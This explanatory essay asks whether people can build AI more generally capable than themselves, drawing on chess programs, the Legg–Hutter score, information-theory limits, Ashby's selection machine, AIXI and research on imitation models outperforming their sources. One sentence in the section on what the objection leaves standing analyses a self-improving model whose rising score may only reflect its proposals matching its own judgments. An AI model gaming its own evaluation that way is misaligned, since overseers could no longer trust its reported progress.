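# How to build a system more generally capable than its builders

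## What it means for a system to exceed its builders

For most of its history, artificial intelligence research has produced machines that do one thing better than the people who made them. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that people have also built bulldozers much stronger than themselves and airplanes much faster. General problem-solving is a harder case because people use that ability to build machines in the first place. It is an open question whether people can build a machine that is better than they are at all kinds of problem-solving, and how they would do it. The answer depends on who counts as a builder and which tasks count.

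### Who the builders are

"Builders" can mean a single designer, the whole team that makes a system, or everyone whose recorded work the system learns from. Chess programs show how much these meanings can differ.

In February 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. Three weeks later its makers gave Scientific American the interview published as *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Asked whether any of them had ever beaten the machine, the programmer Joseph Hoane could recall only one win, by Murray Campbell, the team's best player, against Deep Blue's predecessor. Hoane added that any cheap commercial program could beat him easily. So by early 1996 Deep Blue was better at chess than each of its designers, and almost certainly better than all of them playing together, but not better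 than the best human player.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in their May 1997 rematch. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company had hired additional grandmasters to advise on improvements to the machine. If they count as builders, the machine had to play better to exceed its builders than it would have a year before. A six-game match decided by one point is thin evidence that it did, but chess programs have improved so much since then that one running on a phone can beat the strongest players alive.

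The designers did this through computation rather than by putting their own chess skill into the machine. The 1996 machine examined around 100 million positions per second, covering every possible move up to 12 half-moves ahead and some lines further. Techniques that tried to mimic human judgment "failed miserably", Hoane said. Mediocre players could build a very strong one because they only had to write down the rules, a way of scoring positions and a procedure for searching through them.

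The widest meaning of "builders" matters most for language models, because they learn from text written by millions of people. A model can be compared with the average contributor to that text, with the best contributor at each task, or with what all the contributors could do together. A model that knows a fair amount of law, chemistry and Portuguese has broader knowledge than nearly every contributor, but may still know less than a specialist in each subject.

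### Narrow and general capability

Deep Blue's superiority was limited to chess. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagined a change in the rules of the game. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Narrow capability is skill at one task or a few, while general capability is performance across a very broad range of tasks.

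Tests designed for people can make a narrow system look generally capable. As Legg and Hutter pointed out, a computer, unlike a person, can be just a bundle of programs written to answer IQ questions, and could earn a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else. A handful of high marks is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person, and showing that a system exceeds its builders in general requires evidence from many tasks that have little in common.

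### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful recent definitions. The report was written mostly at Google DeepMind, and Legg and Hutter are among its authors. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Because current models already outdo people in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks by the time it reaches the median on the rest.

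An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain. For example, such a group might be tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

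The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without this limit, they could in principle match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task, so no system could ever count as exceeding them.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI once it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They set this aside, partly because it might set a much higher bar and partly because readers might wrongly conclude that people would have no role left.

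Neither "AGI" nor "ASI" corresponds exactly to exceeding one's builders. An AGI need not exceed its builders, since the engineers who make it are far above the median at engineering. A system at expert level in every field, which the paper places between AGI and ASI, would exceed any single designer, because nobody is an expert in everything. An ASI would exceed any team likely to build it. It is less clear how an ASI would compare with everyone whose work is in the training data, because those people far outnumber the imagined experts but never worked together on one problem.

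### The Legg–Hutter score

These definitions all measure systems against people. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that comparison. In their framework, an agent (the system under test) and an environment (the task) take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a capable agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

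The score adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
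- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.

The environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Simple ones get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight means that an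 agent that prefers simple explanations does better on average.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that records which actions have earned reward after which observations, then takes the best one nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random.

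The score can only be approximated, because no program can compute $K$ in general. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. The score depends on which reference computer one picks, and it is determined almost entirely by environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

A more basic objection is that people care about medicine, engineering, law and whatever else happens in one particular world, not about the average over all computable tasks. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that one could restrict the sum to tasks of current or future human interest, or give such tasks more weight. A hard restriction would invalidate many of the optimality proofs for AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score.

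The objection is strongest when the agent is a person. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score especially well against some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling the human senses. If people do not, a machine could beat its builders on $\Upsilon$ and still be worse at everything they value. The score is more useful when applied more loosely, as Genewein and colleagues also do, to place all systems on one continuous scale where nothing marks the human level as a point at which progress has to stop.

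### How developers make a leading model

The companies with the strongest systems disclose little about how they make them, but the order of the steps is common knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) documents each step for a family of open models. The largest is a neural network with about 375 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input.

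In pretraining, the first stage, the network reads text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. The team repeated this over 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, which gave the model most of its knowledge. People did not write all of this text. The team's own pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining the model family, so it is already unclear whether the builders can be said to have written the training data.

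The team then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens in a shorter stage it calls mid-training. This material was more carefully chosen and included long documents and records of AI agents at work. During this stage, the team also increased the amount of text the model could take in at once to 512,000 tokens.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies of the model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. Each copy acted in a setting such as a software sandbox or a search engine, a verifier scored the outcome, and training adjusted the weights to favour what had succeeded. The team merged the five sets of weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and closed the remaining gaps by training it on demonstrations. Pretraining still took most of the computing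 power in *K2-Horizon*, but Genewein and colleagues report that elsewhere, over the past year, the later stages have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more.

It matters a great deal whether the score comes from a check or a judge. A check is a procedure that reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a proof checker, a test suite or the rules of a game. A judge is a person or another model that rates answers and may be wrong. Developers commonly use checks for mathematics and code, and judges where the aim is to match people's preferences.

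After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but developers can still get better answers from the model by using more computation on each one, which is called test-time compute. The model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and discards some of them before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said a sugar cube, while one that reasoned first considered a pencil and a candle before correctly answering a coffee bean.

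Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a program that runs code, and let them work towards a goal over many steps. A model set up this way is called an agent, and several agents can share a job. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that splits work among multiple agents raised its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, from 88.8% to 91.9%. This cut failures by more than a quarter, at a higher cost.

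In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed mathematics that needs novel insight among the things AI could not do. By late 2026, the strongest systems had surpassed the best people in parts of mathematics, producing results such as a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. Their abilities in other areas are uneven. Genewein and colleagues list learning on the job, very long tasks and robust planning among the weak spots.

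### The views and the disputed points

Five views compete over whether people can build a system more generally capable than themselves, and how:

- No machine can exceed its maker, because it can only give back what people put into it.
- Imitation at scale is enough, because a model that learns from millions of people can combine what no one of them knows.
- Search does it, provided that a reliable check can pick out the candidates that are better than anything people have produced.
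- Many limited workers can add up to a stronger one, as the members of a research institute together solve problems that none could solve alone.
- Systems will improve themselves, an idea that Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* traces to the statistician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine would design better versions of itself.

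The last four are compatible, and a developer could pursue them all at once. The disagreements come down to four points:

- Can a system learn anything new from its own output, or does it need fresh information from outside?
- Do gains on tasks with clear answers, such as proofs and programs, spread to tasks where no check exists?
- Can a system trained on human concepts form new ones, or does it run into what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier?
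- Does self-improvement speed up with each round, or does each gain cost more than the one before until the process dies away?

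## The view that no machine can exceed its maker

The oldest objection to building a machine more capable than its makers is that it can only give back what they put into it. Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to.

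Lovelace expected the engine to outdo people at some things, such as calculating the Moon's motion. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients for this motion, but only 101 of them agreed exactly from one calculation to another. The engine would have removed the errors of computation. But she denied that it could discover mathematical truths that nobody had given it the means to derive.

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

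Programs that learn made this view harder to maintain. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it. His main example was a checkers program from IBM, which scored possible moves by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out from the record of past games which weights best fitted the games won as opposed to those lost, and continued with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, it played markedly better than its programmer, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

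That person was Arthur Samuel, who disagreed with Wiener in a reply published in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". This is surprising from someone whose own program could beat him, but the passage is mostly about will, and a program can play better than its author without having chosen to play. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

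Samuel did not think computers' abilities had a fixed limit either. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified", but also criticised Wiener for assuming in 1952 that tasks difficult for computers were impossible for them.

The dispute depends on what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from the programmer's instructions, however long that takes to work out, then Samuel's statement is true of any program and sets no limit on the program's skill. If it covers only what the programmer knew or could have done, the checkers program is a counterexample. Samuel supplied the factors and the procedure for adjusting them, but the program derived the weights from games.

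### Chollet's argument from civilisation

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, published a newer version of the objection in an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

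Chollet argues that a brain can do little by itself. Children who grow up without human culture do not acquire language, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges. In his view, most of what people call human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and if superhuman AI arrives, billions of people will have built it over many generations. An AI somewhat smarter than one person would be in the same position as a person today, and could not design a mind greater than its own, "no more than any of us can".

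Chollet conceded that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single human. So if "builders" means everyone whose work contributed, people could build something that exceeds each of them. He doubted the next step, in which the AI does the building.

MIRI replied that the argument assumes no single agent can get much further alone on a problem that a civilisation has put great effort into, and that this assumption is false in general. Deep Blue was already a counterexample in chess. After three days of playing Go against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people had learned about the game. MIRI also mentioned a chess game in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Civilisation has far more brainpower than any one mind, but it combines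 that brainpower inefficiently.

MIRI challenged Chollet to explain why designing an AI should be different from winning a board game. One relevant difference is that chess and Go have rules that determine who has won, while no such rule determines whether one general intelligence is better than another. This makes the games weaker evidence than MIRI suggested, but it does not show that a machine cannot exceed its maker.

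Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they mostly do not. MIRI convincingly replies that all human brains are about the same size, run at about the same speed and have nearly the same design, so we can learn little from the differences among them about what a very different design could do. Larger differences between brains can matter much more, since people have walked on the Moon while even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets.

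Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. But that average includes worlds without any regularity. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the next toss is still as likely to be tails as heads, and nobody could learn anything from experience.

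In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. MIRI compared a predictor that always gives heads a 73% chance with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a chance of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. The fixed predictor is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule soon does nearly as well on that coin, and also adapts to a coin with any other bias. A person is more general still, because they would notice the repeating sequence heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time.

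The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, accepted parts of Chollet's essay but not its conclusion. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but he thought that science speeds up because it uses its own results. For example, physics makes better computers possible, which then help people do physics. If that is right, we have no reason to expect improvement to stay slow just because civilisation does the improving.

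### Two theorems about information

The strongest versions of the objection are mathematical. They start from the claim that computation cannot create information. Critics of self-improving AI infer from this that a system cannot learn anything by processing its own output.

The data-processing inequality applies to three random quantities in a chain, $X \to Y \to Z$, where $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$:

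$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits that $Y$ gives about $X$. Suppose $X$ is the number on a licence plate, $Y$ is a blurred photograph of it and $Z$ is a sharpened copy of the photograph. The sharpened copy may be easier to read, but it cannot hold more information about the plate than the blurred one.

The theorem assumes that nothing about $X$ reaches $Z$ by another route. Taking a second photograph or looking up the owner violates this assumption. The theorem also doesn't limit how useful the processing can be.

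Leonid Levin proved a counterpart for individual strings, with no probabilities over them. It uses the complexity $K$ from the Legg–Hutter score, the length of the shortest program that produces something:

$$I(f(x):y) \le I(x:y) + K(f) + c$$

- $x$ is the input, and $f$ is the program that processes it.
- $y$ is any other string, such as a complete description of the thing one wants to know about.
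- $I(x:y)$ is roughly the number of bits by which having $x$ shortens the shortest description of $y$.
- $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest version of the program, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the reference computer.

A program can therefore add no more information about $y$ than the program itself contains. Random numbers do not help much, because the chance of gaining $n$ bits beyond this limit falls roughly as $2^{-n}$. The theorem assumes that the program's only inputs are $x$ and random numbers. The limit is the same however long the program runs.

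### The theorems and self-improving language models

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) applies these limits to language models that train on their own output. A model learns from text about the world and writes more text, and a successor learns from that. If no other information enters this chain, the data-processing inequality applies, and the successor can contain no more information about the world than the original text did.

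They also showed that imitating oneself gives no reason to improve. Let $Q$ be the probabilities that the current model assigns to texts, and $R$ those of its successor. If the successor trains on samples from $Q$ in the usual way, its average loss $L$ (the penalty for giving a low probability to text that does come up) has two parts:

$$L = H(Q) + D(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The first term, $H(Q)$, is the unpredictability of the current model's output, which the successor cannot change. The second term measures how far the successor differs from the current model. It is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Real copies contain errors, but these have no tendency to be improvements, and repeated copying can lose rare material, a failure called model collapse.

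Zenil and colleagues claimed that a system cannot improve itself just by matching its own output, and that something has to distinguish a better successor from one that is merely different. They did not conclude that self-improvement is impossible, and they warned against relying too heavily on the theorems. A theorem prover, a language model and a program that searches for causes are all subject to the same limits when given the same data, so the limits cannot show which of them will find anything.

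### Ashby's answer

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, addressed this objection in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). The objection is that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. Ashby compared this to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could multiply a worker's power, since no machine gives out more work than goes in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running. Energy is conserved, but the stoker's small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

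Ashby's proposal was to do the same with selection. He thought that producing ideas was easy, since any random process produces them in profusion. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given 13-symbol equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also spell out every wrong version of it. The hard part of solving a problem is rejecting the wrong answers, and his machine does this in four steps:

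1. The designer states a condition that the answer must meet. Ashby's example was a form of social organisation with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year.
2. The designer connects a source of random variation, which keeps changing the arrangement under test.
3. A selector lets the changes continue while the condition fails, and blocks them once it holds.
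4. The machine can come to rest only in an arrangement that meets the condition, and the designer need not have foreseen which one that will be.

Ashby had built a small example, the Homeostat, whose task was to keep four needles stable at their central positions. He gave it about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers. When somebody disturbed the machine, it tried these combinations until the needles were stable again. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would work.

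He measured the gain in bits. Someone who chooses between two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection. A secretary who then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection, even though the first choice determined which number to find. In the same way, a designer can choose a short condition and leave a machine to find what satisfies it among more possibilities than the designer could examine.

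The drawback of this method is the time it takes. Ashby estimated that checking every sequence of two moves each in a simplified chess position, at a million sequences a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. Faster machines hardly help with numbers that large, but structure in the problem does. A search through 1,000 components with 100 options each has $100^{1000}$ combinations, but if each component can be tested separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which at one a second take little more than a day. Ashby expected many practical problems to break up in this way, at least partly. The objection therefore fails in principle, but how far a machine can exceed its designer in practice depends on whether the problem has parts that can be tested separately, or some other structure that shortens the search.

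Ashby's earlier paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), made a different point. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a collection of his writings, it argued that a machine able to learn from experience can come to show more design than its designer gave it, because the designer and the environment together are its true designer. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the environment supplies information the designer never had.

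### Why information is not capability

The random search in the 1956 paper needs no such information. This does not violate the information-theoretic limits, because they measure something other than the ability to solve problems.

The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine the result of perfect play from each of the roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions. A short program could in principle take the rules and print the best move in every position, so by Levin's measure a complete table of perfect moves contains hardly more information than the rules do. But no computer could finish running that program. Someone who has just read the rules has all the information needed for perfect play, but still loses to any experienced player. Skill at Go consists largely of results that a person or machine has already computed from the rules.

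Zenil and colleagues gave an example in which this gap can be calculated. A prize lies in one of $n$ boxes, each equally likely to hold it, and a learner has time to open only $b$ of them. The average information gained is

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

The contents of all 1,024 boxes together give the 10 bits needed to locate the prize. A learner who opens half of them gains 5.5 bits on average, and one who opens none gains nothing. Opening more boxes only makes more of the existing information available to the learner.

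*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned from the rules without any human games, even though standard information theory seems to imply that synthetic data adds nothing. By the proposed measure, computation can increase the amount of structure there is to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off produce "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power could deduce gliders from the rules, but anyone else has to discover them, and knowing about them makes the grid easier to predict.

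Mathematics works in much the same way. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can become infinite in finite time. The proof follows from axioms that have been in textbooks for generations, so it contains almost nothing new in Levin's sense, but it is the kind of discovery Lovelace thought a machine could not make.

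### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection is close to Ashby's method without the designer. Mutation and recombination supply the variation, and survival and reproduction do the selecting. Ashby noted the formal similarity. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites evolution against the claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it, since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

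Human evolution is good evidence against the principle that every mind must come from a greater one, but much weaker evidence about how hard the process is to repeat. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out an observer-selection effect. Only intelligent beings ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it arose on their own planet, even if that took enormous luck and almost every other planet failed. Human existence therefore shows that evolution can produce general intelligence, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence less exposed to this effect, such as the separate evolution of sophisticated problem-solving in crows and octopuses.

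In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation evolution had used, as one of several reference points for forecasting AI. She added up the activity of all the nervous systems in the animals that came before humans, over about a billion years, and got roughly $10^{41}$ arithmetic operations. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since used less than a trillionth of that amount to train systems that surpass the best people in parts of mathematics. Most of these systems began by learning from what people had written, so they started from one of evolution's results rather than repeating its search.

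### AIXI and the upper limit

If makers did set a limit on what they could make, one would expect to find it in the theory of ideal agents. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, chooses each action as follows:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $m$ is the last step that the agent plans for.
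- $e_t$ is what the environment returns: an observation and a reward $r_t$.
- $q$ is a program that might be generating the environment, run on a reference computer $U$. Only programs that reproduce everything seen so far still count.
- $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, which sets its weight as in the Legg–Hutter score.

AIXI considers every program that could explain its experience, giving shorter ones more weight. It calculates how much reward each possible plan would earn on average, then takes the first step of the best plan. No agent can get a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI when both AIXI and the score use the same weights, because the score is a weighted average of reward over environments and AIXI chooses its actions to maximize that average.

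One person defined, in a single line, an agent that would outscore its author and everybody else, but nobody can run it. Genewein and colleagues call this ideal Universal AI and place it at the top of their continuous scale of machine intelligence.

Applying the formula requires knowing which of infinitely many programs reproduce the agent's experience. Some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance, so no computer can calculate the sum exactly. Truncating the sum makes it computable but still impractical. Even if every program finished instantly, a machine that tested a billion billion programs per second would need about 80,000 years to test all those of up to 100 bits. AIXI therefore shows that a machine's capability is not limited to its maker's level, but it provides no method for getting closer to the actual limit.

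Some researchers have suggested that language models already approximate the prediction part of AIXI, known as Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on digit sequences from a known set of small programs. A Solomonoff-type predictor that gives a tenth of its weight to a simple digit-counting method can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind that method. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind and the median one was 36.5 bits behind. The tested models are much smaller than the strongest language models, but size did not clearly help among those tested.

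### What the objection leaves standing

A system that only copies its own output cannot surpass what went into it. To surpass it, the system needs new information from outside, or it must use computation to test its output against a standard that does not depend on its own evaluation.

A model can correct its errors with very little outside information. Zenil and colleagues considered a model that updates repeatedly by mixing its own output with data from the world. If the world's share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the model's error shrinks towards zero even though the share does too. If the share falls faster, starting at a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, half of the original error remains permanently. Whether the error disappears depends on whether the sum of the shares grows without limit.

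Humans can contribute almost none of the data if there is a good standard for judging the system's attempts. The rules of a game, a proof checker or a measurement of how fast a program runs will reject bad candidates no matter how confident the system was in them. Zenil and colleagues think the real difficulty is general improvement, where the standard may have to improve along with the system. If the same model proposes changes and judges them, a rising score may only mean that its proposals match its own judgments more closely. In science, the system would also have to decide which quantities to measure and which experiments would distinguish between rival explanations. Even if it chose badly, it could not dictate the experiments' results.

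## The view that imitating many people is enough

A model that imitates millions of people can become better than any one of them. People know different things and make different mistakes, so a model that combines their work can pool their knowledge and cancel out many of their mistakes. On the most optimistic version of this view, developers need only more text and more computing power to build a system that exceeds everyone it learned from.

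### Majority votes

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 43.2\%$, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The gain disappears if the advisers all make the same mistakes, since 101 identical answers tell us no more than one. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy. A majority vote among three is then right 35.2% of the time, and one among 101 only about 2%.

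### When an imitator beats the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can get this benefit just by learning to imitate. In their definition, a model transcends its sources when

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

- $f_i$ is one of the experts. For each question, it gives the probability of every possible answer.
- $\hat{f}$ is the model, which learns from questions that randomly chosen experts have answered.
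- $R$ is the average reward on a set of test questions, such as the share of right answers.

The model therefore has to beat the best expert, and beating the average one is not enough. Zhang and colleagues proved that plain imitation cannot do this in their setting, even with unlimited data:

1. The best possible imitator gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do on average.
2. Its expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards.
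3. An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it.

A perfect imitator of the 101 advisers answers like an adviser picked at random, so it is right 60% of the time. But developers can improve it without any more training by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its own probabilities:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model has learned for answer $y$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to about 69% and 31%. When the temperature is close to zero, the model always gives the most probable answer, which is the one most of the experts gave. This amounts to a majority vote, and it raises the accuracy of the imitator of the 101 advisers from 60% to about 98%.

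Low temperature also helps when the experts are specialists. Suppose a chemist, a lawyer and a doctor answer questions with four options, and each is always right in their own field and guesses in the others. On a chemistry question, the chemist picks the right answer 100% of the time and the others each pick it 25% of the time, an average of 50%, while each wrong answer averages about 17%. If a test covers the three fields equally, each expert scores 50%. So does the model at temperature 1, but at a temperature close to zero it scores 100%.

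### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion chess games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained separate models on the games of players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of moves, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

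At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore nearly 500 rating points above the best players in its training data, and could expect to score more than 90% against them. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources at any temperature.

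Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also played the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

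Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its sources were too similar. A player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but random errors alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. If stronger players share the same gaps in understanding, a vote among them cannot fill those gaps. In common positions, the players' choices did vary less in the data with higher rating limits. But this comparison covers only three data sets and leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position occurs only once. The small size of the networks is another possible explanation, since none of the models got much above 1500.

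Even where the method worked, it removed errors and did not produce new ideas. Zhang and colleagues stressed that their results do not show that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors denoising and add two other routes, selection and generalisation. To test all three, they built a large set of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have seen before. They then created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts produced.

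In the denoising experiment, each expert was right about a given share of the facts and wrong about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20%, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was hardly better than a single expert. Although most experts were wrong, the right answer was usually the most common one because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.

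Selection relies on people's tendency to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text about their own field. An imitator of this text is right $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%$ of the time on legal questions, and equally often on chemistry questions. Each expert averages 70% across the two fields, so plain imitation is enough to beat both of them overall, even at temperature 1. This does not contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

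Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Given enough experts, the model's answers were almost all correct. Its accuracy also rose as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

Generalisation means answering a question that none of the experts could answer. For example, one expert may know who founded a company and another may know where that person was born, but neither can say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 combinations that individual experts knew. It learned nearly all the single facts, but answered only 34% of questions that combined facts from different experts correctly. A simple statistical shortcut scored 20%. Rephrasing the single facts in the training data raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate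 step raised it to over 60%, because this split the question into two easier ones, each of which an expert in the data could answer.

The exact percentages depend on the invented facts and the simple sentences, so they are weak evidence of how well a large model would do. But they show that each route can work, and that combining knowledge is much harder than collecting it. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover discovering skills that none of the sources had.

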